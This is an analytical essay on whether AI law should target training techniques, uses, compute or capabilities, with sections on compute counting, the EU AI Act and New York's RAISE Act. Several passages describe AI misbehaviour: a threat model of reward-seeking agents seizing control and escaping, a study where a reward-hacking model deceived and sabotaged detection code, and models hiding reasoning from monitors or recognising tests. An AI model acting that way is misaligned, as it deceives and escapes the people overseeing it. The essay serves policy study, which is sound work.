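# Regulating AI by training technique, by activity or by computing power

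## What can a rule about AI take as its target?

A binding rule on the people and companies that develop, sell or use artificial intelligence needs a trigger, a fact about a model or its use that brings a legal duty into force. The term "artificial intelligence" is itself a poor trigger. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) reviewed definitions proposed by computer scientists, legal scholars and governments and found them vague and much too broad, since many would cover a harmless game-playing program. He advised legislators to target the source of the danger directly, whether that is how developers make a system, what people use it for or what it can do. Legislators have since added the computing power used in development. Companies can often build a capable system in more than one way, so the choice of trigger influences which way they choose as well as what they are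 forbidden to do.

### How developers make a model

Much of the recent debate concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Each model consists of a vast set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in small steps to improve the model's output.

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large corpus of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and policies on access to computing power or data affect this stage in particular. A limit on chips or computing power therefore has the most effect at this stage.

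Post-training then turns the text predictor into something useful. Its most important method at present is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. In mathematics and programming, a checker can score attempts automatically, and developers use this to teach models to work through long chains of reasoning. A law that bans or restricts RL would apply at this stage.

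In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" instead of discovering good answers by trial and error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a teacher, it cannot directly improve the best models, but it spreads their abilities quickly and cheaply. A rule about training methods could restrict distillation, while a limit on computing power would hardly affect it.

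Once training ends, testers can measure what the finished model can do, and a rule about capabilities applies at that point, or earlier if they test unfinished versions. A rule about activities applies when somebody uses the model. Running the model, which engineers call inference, also requires chips, and newer models use more computing power on hard questions because they reason at length before answering. A restriction on chips therefore affects inference as well as training.

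The names of the training stages reflect how developers organize their work more than they mark separate processes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* that one update rule can be used for all of them. Pretraining raises the probability that the model assigns to the text in its corpus. Suitable forms of reinforcement learning do the same with the model's own answers. The model writes several answers to a question, the wrong ones are discarded, and the update raises the probability of the right ones, weighting each by one divided by the share that were right. If two answers in eight are correct, each of the two counts four times. Corpus text and the model's correct answers can therefore be combined in one mixture whose proportions change during training. On reasoning puzzles, with a small model of 124 million parameters, the mixed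 method was more accurate than the staged one for the same total computing power.

The algebra also covers answers that a different model wrote, and in that case there is no sharp line between RL and distillation. A law against "the reinforcement learning stage" would target a stage that a developer can merge into the rest of training. The developer would still have to generate answers and grade them, so a legislator could target those acts instead.

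### Four kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | What triggers it | A real example |
|---|---|---|
| Technique rule | How developers build or train a system | The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, which defined AI by a list of methods |
| Activity rule | What people do with a system, whatever method produced it | San Francisco's ban on facial recognition for law enforcement |
| Input rule | What goes into development, mainly chips and computing power | The EU AI Act's extra duties for models whose training took more than 10^25 operations |
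| Capability rule | What a system can do, as measured by tests | Safeguards that several developers added in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models would help novices make weapons |

The capability example is voluntary, but Schuett pointed to a similar, older rule in legislation. The EU's data protection law attaches duties to a system's ability to make decisions without human involvement, though it does not require the system to be tested.

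Real laws combine these kinds of target. The European draft's list of methods included statistical approaches and search, and *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) objected that this made almost all software count as AI. Schuett thought such fears were overdone, because the substance of the draft came from combining that list with a second list of high-risk uses. He favoured combining targets in general, for instance in a rule on police facial recognition that covers only systems built with one named method. Each added condition narrows the rule and spares more harmless cases, but it also gives developers another way to avoid the rule.

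In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that regulators should use computing power only to select models for a closer look, and then base most safeguards on tests of capability. The EU rule largely follows this pattern. The developer of a model above its computing-power threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents.

### Counting training compute

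Input rules need a quantity, and the usual one is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The standard unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's performance, in operations per second, to the car's speed.

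A short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). For each token, the computer runs the model forwards to get a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more, for a total of about six.

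Take a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) and a corpus of ten trillion tokens (10^13). Then

C ≈ 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations.

The estimate leaves out the computation that grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once. Researchers also differ on which parameters to count in N. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares two influential studies, one of which counted every parameter while the other left out those that encode vocabulary and position. Leaving them out matters mainly for small models, where *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns of systematic bias. Heim and Koessler thought these details unimportant for regulators, since the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year.

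Somebody who knows neither N nor D can calculate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that peak they reached. According to Heim and Koessler, an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. The model in the example would need about 32,000 chip-weeks at that speed. At half speed, which is more realistic, some 5,000 chips would need about three months. The European Commission (2025) covers the subject in an annex to its guidelines for developers. A developer may either track chip use or calculate from the model's architecture, according to *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a briefing by the law firm BCLP.

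Deciding which operations count is harder, and Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard. Most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run, while the EU AI Act counts all operations meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model.

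That argument is weaker now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from computing power applied when models are used. The best split between training stages also varies. In experiments reported in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share of the budget for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew, for a model of 20 million parameters. Larger models sometimes gained more from further pretraining, at least when measured by whether any of 16 attempts succeeded. These models are tiny by commercial standards, so the percentages will not carry over, but the results count against any rule that treats post-training as negligible.

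RL does not fit the formula neatly either, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them, and something has to grade those attempts. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, follows the EU's hardware method and counts 32 chips used only to run a grading model during each RL stage. A regulator who counted only updates to the trained model would miss those chips.

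An input rule can target quantities other than total training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Some limit total training compute, one sets a separate, lower limit for post-training, and others limit the processing speed of computing facilities. The survey also distinguishes compute caps, which a developer may not exceed, from thresholds above which the developer needs a licence or must accept monitoring.

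Training totals leave out inference compute. Generating text needs only the forward run, which takes about 2N operations per token, or 2 × 10^11 for the model in the example. Once the model has generated 3 × 10^13 tokens, three times the size of its training corpus, inference has used as much computing power as training did. Pistillo and colleagues note that for widely used systems, cumulative inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

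### Prescribing the means or the result

Regulators of railways, factories and power stations faced a similar choice long before AI. A design standard specifies exactly what a firm must do, while a performance standard specifies the result and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), a report on a workshop of researchers and officials from a dozen US agencies, illustrates the difference with plants beside a railway line. A loose performance standard requires the railway to keep the plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view. A tight one requires a gap of three feet between plants and track. A design standard might prescribe the weedkiller and the dates for spraying it.

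US federal policy favours rules that target results. *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, in The Regulatory Review, recounts that a presidential order has required federal agencies since the early 1990s to specify performance objectives wherever feasible. Firms can then look for the cheapest way to comply, and the rule still works when technology changes. Several workshop participants thought performance standards were probably preferable in the vast majority of situations, but they and others acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence for this.

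Performance standards depend on measurement. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions with a monitor, but nobody can measure a reactor's meltdown rate that way. The regulator then has to rely on predictions, and may end up prescribing in detail how firms must make them. Some participants thought design standards were preferable where the risk is high and a known technology works well.

A ban on a training technique is a design standard that forbids one method and leaves the others open. Capability rules come closest to performance standards. Like capability rules, activity rules apply regardless of method, though they often forbid a kind of conduct without measuring any harm. An input rule also allows any method, but it limits how much of one input a developer can use or imposes duties on developers who use a lot of it. Coglianese and colleagues treat design and performance standards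 as ends of a spectrum. They also describe hybrids such as the equivalency clause, which lets a firm depart from the prescribed design if it proves that it can achieve an equally good result. A ban on a technique could include such a clause.

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that general-purpose AI models have too many functions, and too many different risks, for a single prescriptive code. They also see difficulties for performance standards and liability. The obvious difficulty is measurement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, and adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment.

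### Four tests for a target

Training compute is an indirect measure of risk. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability can bring more risk. Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, concede that every step is imperfect and call compute a very crude proxy. Training techniques are more directly linked to some hazards. Reinforcement learning in particular is prone to reward hacking, in which a system exploits loopholes in its scoring instead of doing the task. But many systems trained this way are harmless, and Schuett concluded that no single technique accounts for the risks that matter.

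Possible targets differ in how easily an outsider can observe them. Compute has an advantage because a company that rents out chips can count the hours a customer uses without seeing the model or its data. Schuett judged it easy to establish which technique a system uses, but that assumes access to the developer's records. Activities vary more, since anyone can inspect a product on sale, but outsiders know very little about the models that companies run only for themselves.

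A rule is easier to evade when developers can switch to an unrestricted method, input or design that serves the same purpose. Heim and Koessler consider compute thresholds hard to evade because a developer who uses less compute with the same architecture and algorithm gets a weaker model. They class better algorithms as natural progress rather than evasion. This distinction matters little to a regulator, because better algorithms let an equally strong model fall below the threshold whatever the developer's motive.

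A general ban on RL would stop its use in robots and recommendation systems. It would also remove a tool for making models behave well, since developers use RL to make chatbots' answers fit human preferences. Compute thresholds can spare small developers because computing costs rise with the number of operations. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^25-operation run at about $7 million in 2024, and of a 10^26-operation run at $70 million. But the number of operations a dollar buys was doubling roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold that exempts universities and small firms when a parliament passes it may cover some of them a few years later.

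## Why ban a training technique rather than limit AI in general?

Supporters of a ban on one training technique have to show why that technique is worse than the rest of AI. Their four main arguments are that the danger comes from the technique itself, that some techniques remove a means of oversight, that a narrow ban leaves most AI unrestricted, and that it covers small models that a compute threshold would miss.

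### Agents that no test can clear

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in Science, made the best-known case that the method is the danger. Their target is the long-term planning agent, an algorithm built to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. The central example is an agent that developers train with RL to earn rewards far in the future. Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the reasoning more fully in a 2024 podcast interview with the Center for AI Policy. It runs roughly like this:

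1. RL trains an agent to choose actions that bring reward, and an advanced agent will be very good at it.
2. People control the reward and can withhold it. An agent that plans far enough ahead can expect more reward if it takes over the process that hands out reward and removes anyone who might interfere.
3. An agent that is able to escape human control will therefore probably try.
4. No safety test can show that a particular agent would not try.
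5. Nobody has another way to show it.
6. So developers should not build such agents once they are capable enough to succeed.

A toy calculation shows why the proposal covers only agents that are both capable and far-sighted. Suppose an agent earns r units of reward per step by doing what people want, and could earn at most 1. Seizing control takes k steps, during which it earns nothing, and succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, it earns the maximum until step T; if it fails, it earns nothing more. Seizing control pays when

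p(T − k) > rT.

With r = 0.9, p = 0.95 and k = 100, an agent does better by not cooperating only if it looks more than 1,900 steps ahead. If its chance of success is below 0.9, it does better by cooperating, however far ahead it looks.

Cohen himself has proposed an RL agent to which the argument does not apply. It works with a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it receives before the door opens, so nothing it does to the outside world can increase that reward. He concedes that this isolation would be inconvenient for many commercial uses. But the design shows that the argument supports a ban on long-horizon agents, not on all RL.

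The fourth premise rests on the difficulty of finding out whether a system would escape without giving it the chance. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Cohen worked, presents this dilemma. Testers could fake the chance, which Cohen expects to work on agents that cannot recognise a test and to fail on the first one that can, because an agent that knows it must pass a test before release has a reason to behave. Years of good results on weaker agents would then not show how that agent would behave. This worry is less hypothetical than it was in 2024, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models more often tell tests from real use. The dilemma concerns tests of behaviour, however, and the fifth premise would fail if people could read an agent's reasoning or the state of its network.

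The first two premises are easier to doubt. Training strengthens behaviour that scored well, but the finished model need not care about its score. It might have learned to care about the task or about approval, or picked up a set of habits with no single goal. Cohen answers that an agent which stays open-minded about what brings reward will do better in a complicated world, so strong training should favour such agents. He also said in 2024 that chatbots were only weak reinforcement learners, since most of their strength came from imitating human text. Developers have put more into reinforcement learning since then, which makes his argument more relevant to current models but does not show whether it is right.

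Other researchers share the worry about agents but reject the focus on training method. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose that regulators measure and limit a system's agency directly, as a property separate from its intelligence. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues for rules based on how autonomously agents operate, "regardless of how they are developed", because people can check a single action but not a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised ones. A developer could produce such a sequence by wrapping a plain text predictor in software that repeatedly prompts it for the next action. If that system is as dangerous as one trained by RL, RL is the wrong thing to ban.

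### A model that learned to cheat

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a paper the AI company Anthropic published in November 2025, describes the experiment that supporters of a technique rule can most easily cite. It examined what happened when training rewarded cheating. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early so that the checker records a pass. They then trained the model with RL on real coding environments from the development of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, choosing ones in which the cheats worked.

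The model learned to cheat, but it also changed in ways nobody had trained it to. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how it spontaneously drifted into deception and sabotage. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model cooperated with malicious actors and hid dangerous intent 70% of the time. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

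The researchers primed the model and chose exploitable tasks, so these percentages do not estimate how often commercial models behave this way. But they show that flawed scoring of one narrow skill can affect how a model behaves in general, as someone who thinks the method is dangerous would predict.

The rest of the experiment supports the other side. When Anthropic added RL based on human preferences, which developers use to teach honesty and harmlessness, the model behaved well in ordinary conversation but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, and so did changing the instructions given during training. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but did not become more widely misaligned, while strict instructions against cheating made the misalignment worse. Earning reward by cheating probably teaches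 a model to be a rule-breaker only when cheating is against the rules.

The training algorithm was the same in the good and bad cases, but the developers differed in what they rewarded and what they told the model about it. This supports requiring developers to close loopholes in scoring, or to test for their effects, more than it supports banning RL, which would remove the remedy as well as the cause.

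### Reasoning that people can read

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each by passing vectors (long lists of numbers) up through a fixed stack of layers. A high layer's results can return to the lower layers only through the token the model writes, so a long series of steps, each depending on the last, has to go through the text. Engineers call this written reasoning the chain of thought.

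Korbak, Balesni and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that models' written reasoning gives developers an unusual chance to watch for trouble. They said this reasoning might be readable because models need to write down their steps on hard tasks and tend to do so on easier ones anyway. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their scoring.

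OpenAI has since measured how much reading a model's reasoning helps to catch bad behaviour. Its paper *Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad behaviour it catches by the share of innocent behaviour it lets pass. A coin toss scores 0.25, and a monitor that catches 80% of the bad behaviour and clears 95% of the innocent behaviour scores 0.76. OpenAI's summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, finds that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor.

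From here the argument for a technique rule needs three more steps:

1. Certain methods let models reason without readable text, or teach them to disguise it.
2. Those methods make models better or cheaper, so competing developers will adopt them.
3. No other means of oversight can yet replace reading the reasoning.

The proposal to forbid those methods by law goes further than Korbak and colleagues did. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding what to train and release. They also warned against firm commitments to preserve readable reasoning in its present form, because training a model's reasoning directly might make the model safer.

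The looped transformer has caused more alarm than any other method. It sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it writes a token. A model with 48 layers and four loops has an effective depth of 192, and can do more reasoning without writing it out. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly uses this design. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation on a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Forkast reports that the ability to shape the reasoning text on request rose from 16.1% in the previous model to 60.9% in Astra. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies would probably copy the design and take it further.

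OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that most of the evidence comes from tests that instruct the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions. A model may therefore be getting safer while becoming harder to monitor, as Mills (2026) observed in *AI models are becoming unknowable*. This makes its overall safety hard to judge, because people rely partly on monitoring to find out whether a model is unsafe.

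How much of the change comes from looping? Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested this on Ouro, a family of small looped models from the Chinese company ByteDance whose number of loops researchers can vary. They slipped the correct answer into a question as the user's guess and told the model to hide that it had relied on it. A second model then judged whether the reasoning admitted using the guess. These are the scores for the version with 1.4 billion parameters, where 100% means that the monitor flagged at least as many cases as the guess must have influenced:

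| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, more loops did not bring a comparable decline. Looped models were also not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. That comparison is noisy because the models also differ in their training data, and all of them are far smaller than Astra. Still, it gives a legislator little reason to think that looping itself makes models harder to monitor.

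In 2025, Korbak and colleagues listed four threats to chain-of-thought monitorability: more RL, direct training on the reasoning text, indirect pressure on it, and new architectures. The list did not include better pretraining. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and colleagues there have since reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that better pretraining improves a model's ability to reason without writing anything down. draganover collected further evidence of this link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026). Korbak and colleagues did foresee that models might do more in their internal vectors, but a law that copied their list would have missed one of the main ways this is happening.

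Even the evidence on RL has shifted. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that leading models had little control over their reasoning text, and less after more post-training. Eight months later, Pachocki and his colleagues found that RL can increase that control. The two findings may well be compatible, since results can depend on the model and the kind of training. But the shift makes legislating harder in practice, because a ban written in the spring would have relied on different evidence from one written in the autumn.

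The narrowest candidate for a ban is direct training on the reasoning text, which punishes a model for writing down a bad intention. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by the blogger thezvi, popularised an informal norm against it after OpenAI's researchers showed that models trained this way hide their intent and keep cheating. Google later found the same effect in a small training run. According to the safety documentation for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the reasoning did not mention 11.2% of reward hacks at the start of the run and 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

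This is better evidence against a single technique than anything on looping, but a ban would not fully solve the problem. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model trained only to produce safe-looking answers can learn to write safe-looking reasoning as well. A law against rewarding or punishing the reasoning text would also forbid some useful training, unless it made an exception. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The stage was tested on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it made the reasoning easier to monitor in each.

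Some people go further and hold that RL makes AI easier to oversee. They compare a large text predictor that solves problems without writing out its steps with a smaller, equally capable one that RL has trained to write them out. An overseer can read the reasoning of only the second model. The 2026 findings partly support this view, since better pretraining does reduce a model's need to write out its steps. However, RL can give a model more control over what it writes, which makes the written steps a less reliable record of its reasoning. A ban on RL could still make models' reasoning less visible if it led developers to put their effort into pretraining instead.

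Monitorability can be lost in many ways, so a rule that protects it directly looks more promising than a rule against any one cause. Fortune reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. The EU has taken a smaller step. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that under the EU's code of practice, AI developers file their reporting on monitorability with the EU's AI Office. An industry-wide standard would need an agreed way to measure monitorability, which does not yet exist. OpenAI calls even its own two measures, silent ability and control over the text, imperfect proxies.

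### What a narrow ban leaves alone

A general limit on AI restricts systems that nobody fears as well as those that some people fear. If the danger comes from agents with long-term goals, and society can get most of what it wants from AI without such agents, then a ban on building them sacrifices little. This argument depends mostly on whether society can in fact get those benefits without them.

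*Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes "Scientist AI", an example of what a ban on a training technique might still permit. The system has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It has no goals of its own and takes no actions in the world. People could use it to speed up research, or as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from an agent's proposed action and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

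Cohen would also allow systems that purely imitate people. Such a system may need more than human intelligence to predict what a person will write next, but the text it produces is only about as effective as that person's. On this view, no improvement in the imitation would make the system superhuman at pursuing a goal.

Other parts of the same literature raise problems for this exemption. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that an AI which had only learned to imitate human goals could still overtake people, because it can run as many copies that exchange information much faster than people do. Cohen thinks it plausible that retraining a strong imitator toward some other objective would unlock abilities it already has. If so, a developer could do most of the training legally and leave a short final stage to someone willing to break the law. Someone could also turn a Scientist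 AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Safety would therefore depend on controlling access to the model as well as on how developers train it.

Bengio and colleagues describe today's leading systems as "increasingly capable generalist agents", so in practice the ban may cover the products that companies most want to sell. Cohen accepts that his rule would stop some harmless systems, and doubts that anyone can precisely define the dangerous ones, but he thinks the risk justifies the loss. Readers who find his first two premises weak will think the loss too great, and no one has yet built a Scientist AI to test how much of the lost value it would replace.

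### Small models

A compute threshold is designed to exempt small models, while a rule on a training technique covers them unless it specifically exempts them. That matters if the danger comes from the kind of system rather than its size. Developers quickly apply techniques to small models too. ByteDance's looped models, for example, have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and anyone can download them.

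Small models built with a worrying technique are mostly weak. Wang and colleagues left out agent and coding tasks because they were too hard for publicly available looped models. They also excluded one looped model with 3.5 billion parameters from their main tests because it reasoned too poorly. A rule covering every such model would mostly affect university researchers, including those studying whether the technique is dangerous.

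Cohen and colleagues would ban only "sufficiently capable" agents, and they want strict controls on the resources needed to build them. When asked how a regulator would recognise such an agent, Cohen suggested listing dangerous capabilities and estimating the training and resources that would produce them. Training compute could serve as a crude floor below which the ban would not apply. He would not commit to a figure and mentioned anything from 10^20-something to 10^30-something operations. The most prominent proposal for regulating by technique therefore also includes rules based on inputs and capabilities. To spare harmless small models, it leaves most small models outside the ban.

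Cohen also wants the ban to loosen once researchers learn how to build such agents safely. This partly answers the objection that a ban locks in today's guess about which methods are dangerous. But a provision for lifting the ban would not extend it to a method, such as better pretraining, that turns out to be a problem after the law has passed. To do that, the legislature would have to let a regulator amend the list of banned methods, and the regulator would need to know what developers are doing in their training runs.

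## Can a training technique be defined in law and its use detected?

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 included a list of AI methods that a regulator could amend. The Council and the Parliament, which both had to agree on the law, removed the list. Other legislators have since tried different wordings, with mixed success.

### What legislators have written so far

The Commission's draft defined an AI system as software developed with one or more of the techniques in Annex I. The annex had three entries: machine learning, "including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning"; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. The draft named reinforcement learning but did not define it, and had little need to, because the list only determined which systems the law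 covered.

The Council, which represents the member states, shortened the list to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches and moved it into the definition. It did this because the law needed clear criteria for telling AI from simpler software, according to its press release *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022).

The Act as adopted does not list techniques in its definition of an AI system. It defines one as a system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that autonomy concerns how a system interacts with its surroundings, not the choice of technique. Yet a recital names machine learning and logic-based approaches as the methods that make inference possible, and the guidelines exclude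 systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Logistic regression learns its parameters from data, as a neural network does. A hospital that uses it to estimate a patient's risk of disease may reasonably be unsure whether its system meets the definition, and the guidelines are not binding.

The Act does ban one method outright. Article 5 forbids AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV. This ban is easier to write than a ban on a training method, because the scraping is itself what legislators wanted to stop. A company that switches to photographs people have agreed to supply has done what legislators intended. The database also remains as evidence. The word "untargeted" is a weakness, since a company could start from a very long list of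 names and argue that its scraping was targeted.

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, the lawyer Hernández (2025) objects that Article 5 prohibits selling or using certain systems but leaves companies free to build them internally. This gap matters little for scraping, because running the scraper is already a use, but it would leave most of the problem with a dangerous training method unaddressed.

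China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, are named after a technique but mostly regulate products. They cover generative and synthetic algorithms that produce text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, and give deep learning and virtual reality as examples. Providers must label synthetic content and verify their users' identities. A provider that replaced its neural network with another generative algorithm would still have to label its content, so the rules continue to apply as technology changes, but they give no one a reason to prefer one method over another.

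New York came closer to regulating a method of training language models. In June 2025, the state's legislature passed a bill with safety duties for large developers of "frontier models", according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. A model also qualified if a developer produced it by "knowledge distillation" from a model of that size and spent more than $5 million on computing. The bill defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

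A developer's lawyer could have found several ways out of those few lines:

- A student as large as its teacher is not "smaller".
- A student that copies only the teacher's programming skill arguably lacks "similar or equivalent capabilities".
- If the teacher grades the student's attempts instead of supplying answers, the training is RL and arguably not "supervised learning".
- The clause covered students of models that qualified by size, so a student's own student was free.
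- The duties fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that distilled a rival's best model for $10 million owed nothing.

The clause would mainly have stopped large developers from escaping their duties by moving customers to distilled models, which may be all its drafters wanted.

New York's distillation clause never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition of changes. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment she signed in March 2026 repealed the whole article and replaced it with one modelled on California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the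 distillation clause is gone.

The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that takes effect on January 1, 2027, mentions reinforcement learning only to count its operations towards the 10^26 threshold, along with those of the original training run and any fine-tuning. The Act originally attached a rule about training technique to its computing-power threshold, but this version keeps only the threshold.

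### Drafting a ban on long-task reinforcement learning

A legislature that accepts the case against far-sighted agents and wants to ban "reinforcement learning on long tasks" would have to define both "reinforcement learning" and "long tasks".

The legislature could define "long" as more than 1,000 steps, where a step is an action outside the model's own text, such as running a command. But a model could reason for 50,000 tokens without taking a step, and a developer could lower the count by putting fifty commands into one script. The legislature could instead count the hours a skilled person would need to do the task, but then someone, usually the developer, would have to estimate those hours for every training task.

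The legislature could define "reinforcement learning" by borrowing from the European Commission's guidelines, which describe systems that "learn from data collected from their own experience through a 'reward' function". They describe supervised learning as learning from inputs paired with correct outputs. A developer can train a system in a way that fits both descriptions.

The developer lets the model attempt each task many times, throws away the failures and fine-tunes the model on the successes. To see how close this is to RL, let π(y) be the probability that the model writes the attempt y, and let the reward R(y) be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The probability of success is then

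p = Σ π(y) R(y),

summed over all possible attempts. RL adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that raises p fastest, which is the gradient ∇p. Because ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y),

∇p = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y) = p × (the average of ∇log π(y) over successful attempts).

The failures have dropped out, since their reward is zero. Fine-tuning on successes means raising the average log-probability of the successful attempts, so its first step follows

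the average of ∇log π(y) over successful attempts.

On average, the fine-tuning and RL updates point in the same direction and differ only in length, by a factor of p, the model's success rate. If the model succeeds one time in five, a developer who sets the fine-tuning step size to a fifth of the RL step size makes the same average change to the model.

Commercial RL usually pushes down the failed attempts as well, and a drafter might hope to define the technique that way. It would not help much. The probabilities of all attempts always add up to one, so the average of ∇log π(y) over all attempts is zero, and therefore

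(average over failures) = −p/(1 − p) × (average over successes).

Training a model away from its failed attempts has, on average, the same effect as training it towards its successful ones. Using both reduces noise when the developer has only a few attempts to learn from, so a ban on learning from failures would make training less efficient without changing its outcome.

The equivalence holds only for successful attempts that the current model has just written, because each update changes the model and older successes reflect what it used to do. A developer who trains for a long time on one batch gets something weaker than RL, while one who collects a new batch after every update is doing RL under another name. Engineers work everywhere between those extremes, so a rule separating them would need a numerical limit, such as a maximum number of rounds of collection and retraining.

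Distillation is a simpler way to avoid a ban on RL. A developer trains a new model on the outputs of one that somebody else trained with RL, perhaps abroad or before the ban. This developer uses no rewards and may not know how the original model was trained. Distillation cannot improve on the best models, so a ban would still slow the leading developer if it covered every model that could be distilled. If it left some out, it would mostly change who does the RL.

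Evolutionary search avoids calculating how likely the model was to write anything. The developer makes n copies of the model, adds a small random change σεᵢ to the parameters θ of each copy, and lets every copy attempt the tasks. The parameters then move towards the changes that scored well:

θ_new = θ + (α/nσ) Σ Rᵢ εᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the score of copy i and α sets the step size. Whether this counts as reinforcement learning depends on whom one asks. It is certainly trial and error with a reward. Engineers have long thought it wasteful for large models, but a ban on the alternative would give them a reason to look again. A developer can also leave the parameters alone and evolve the instructions and software around the model, in which case no training happens at all.

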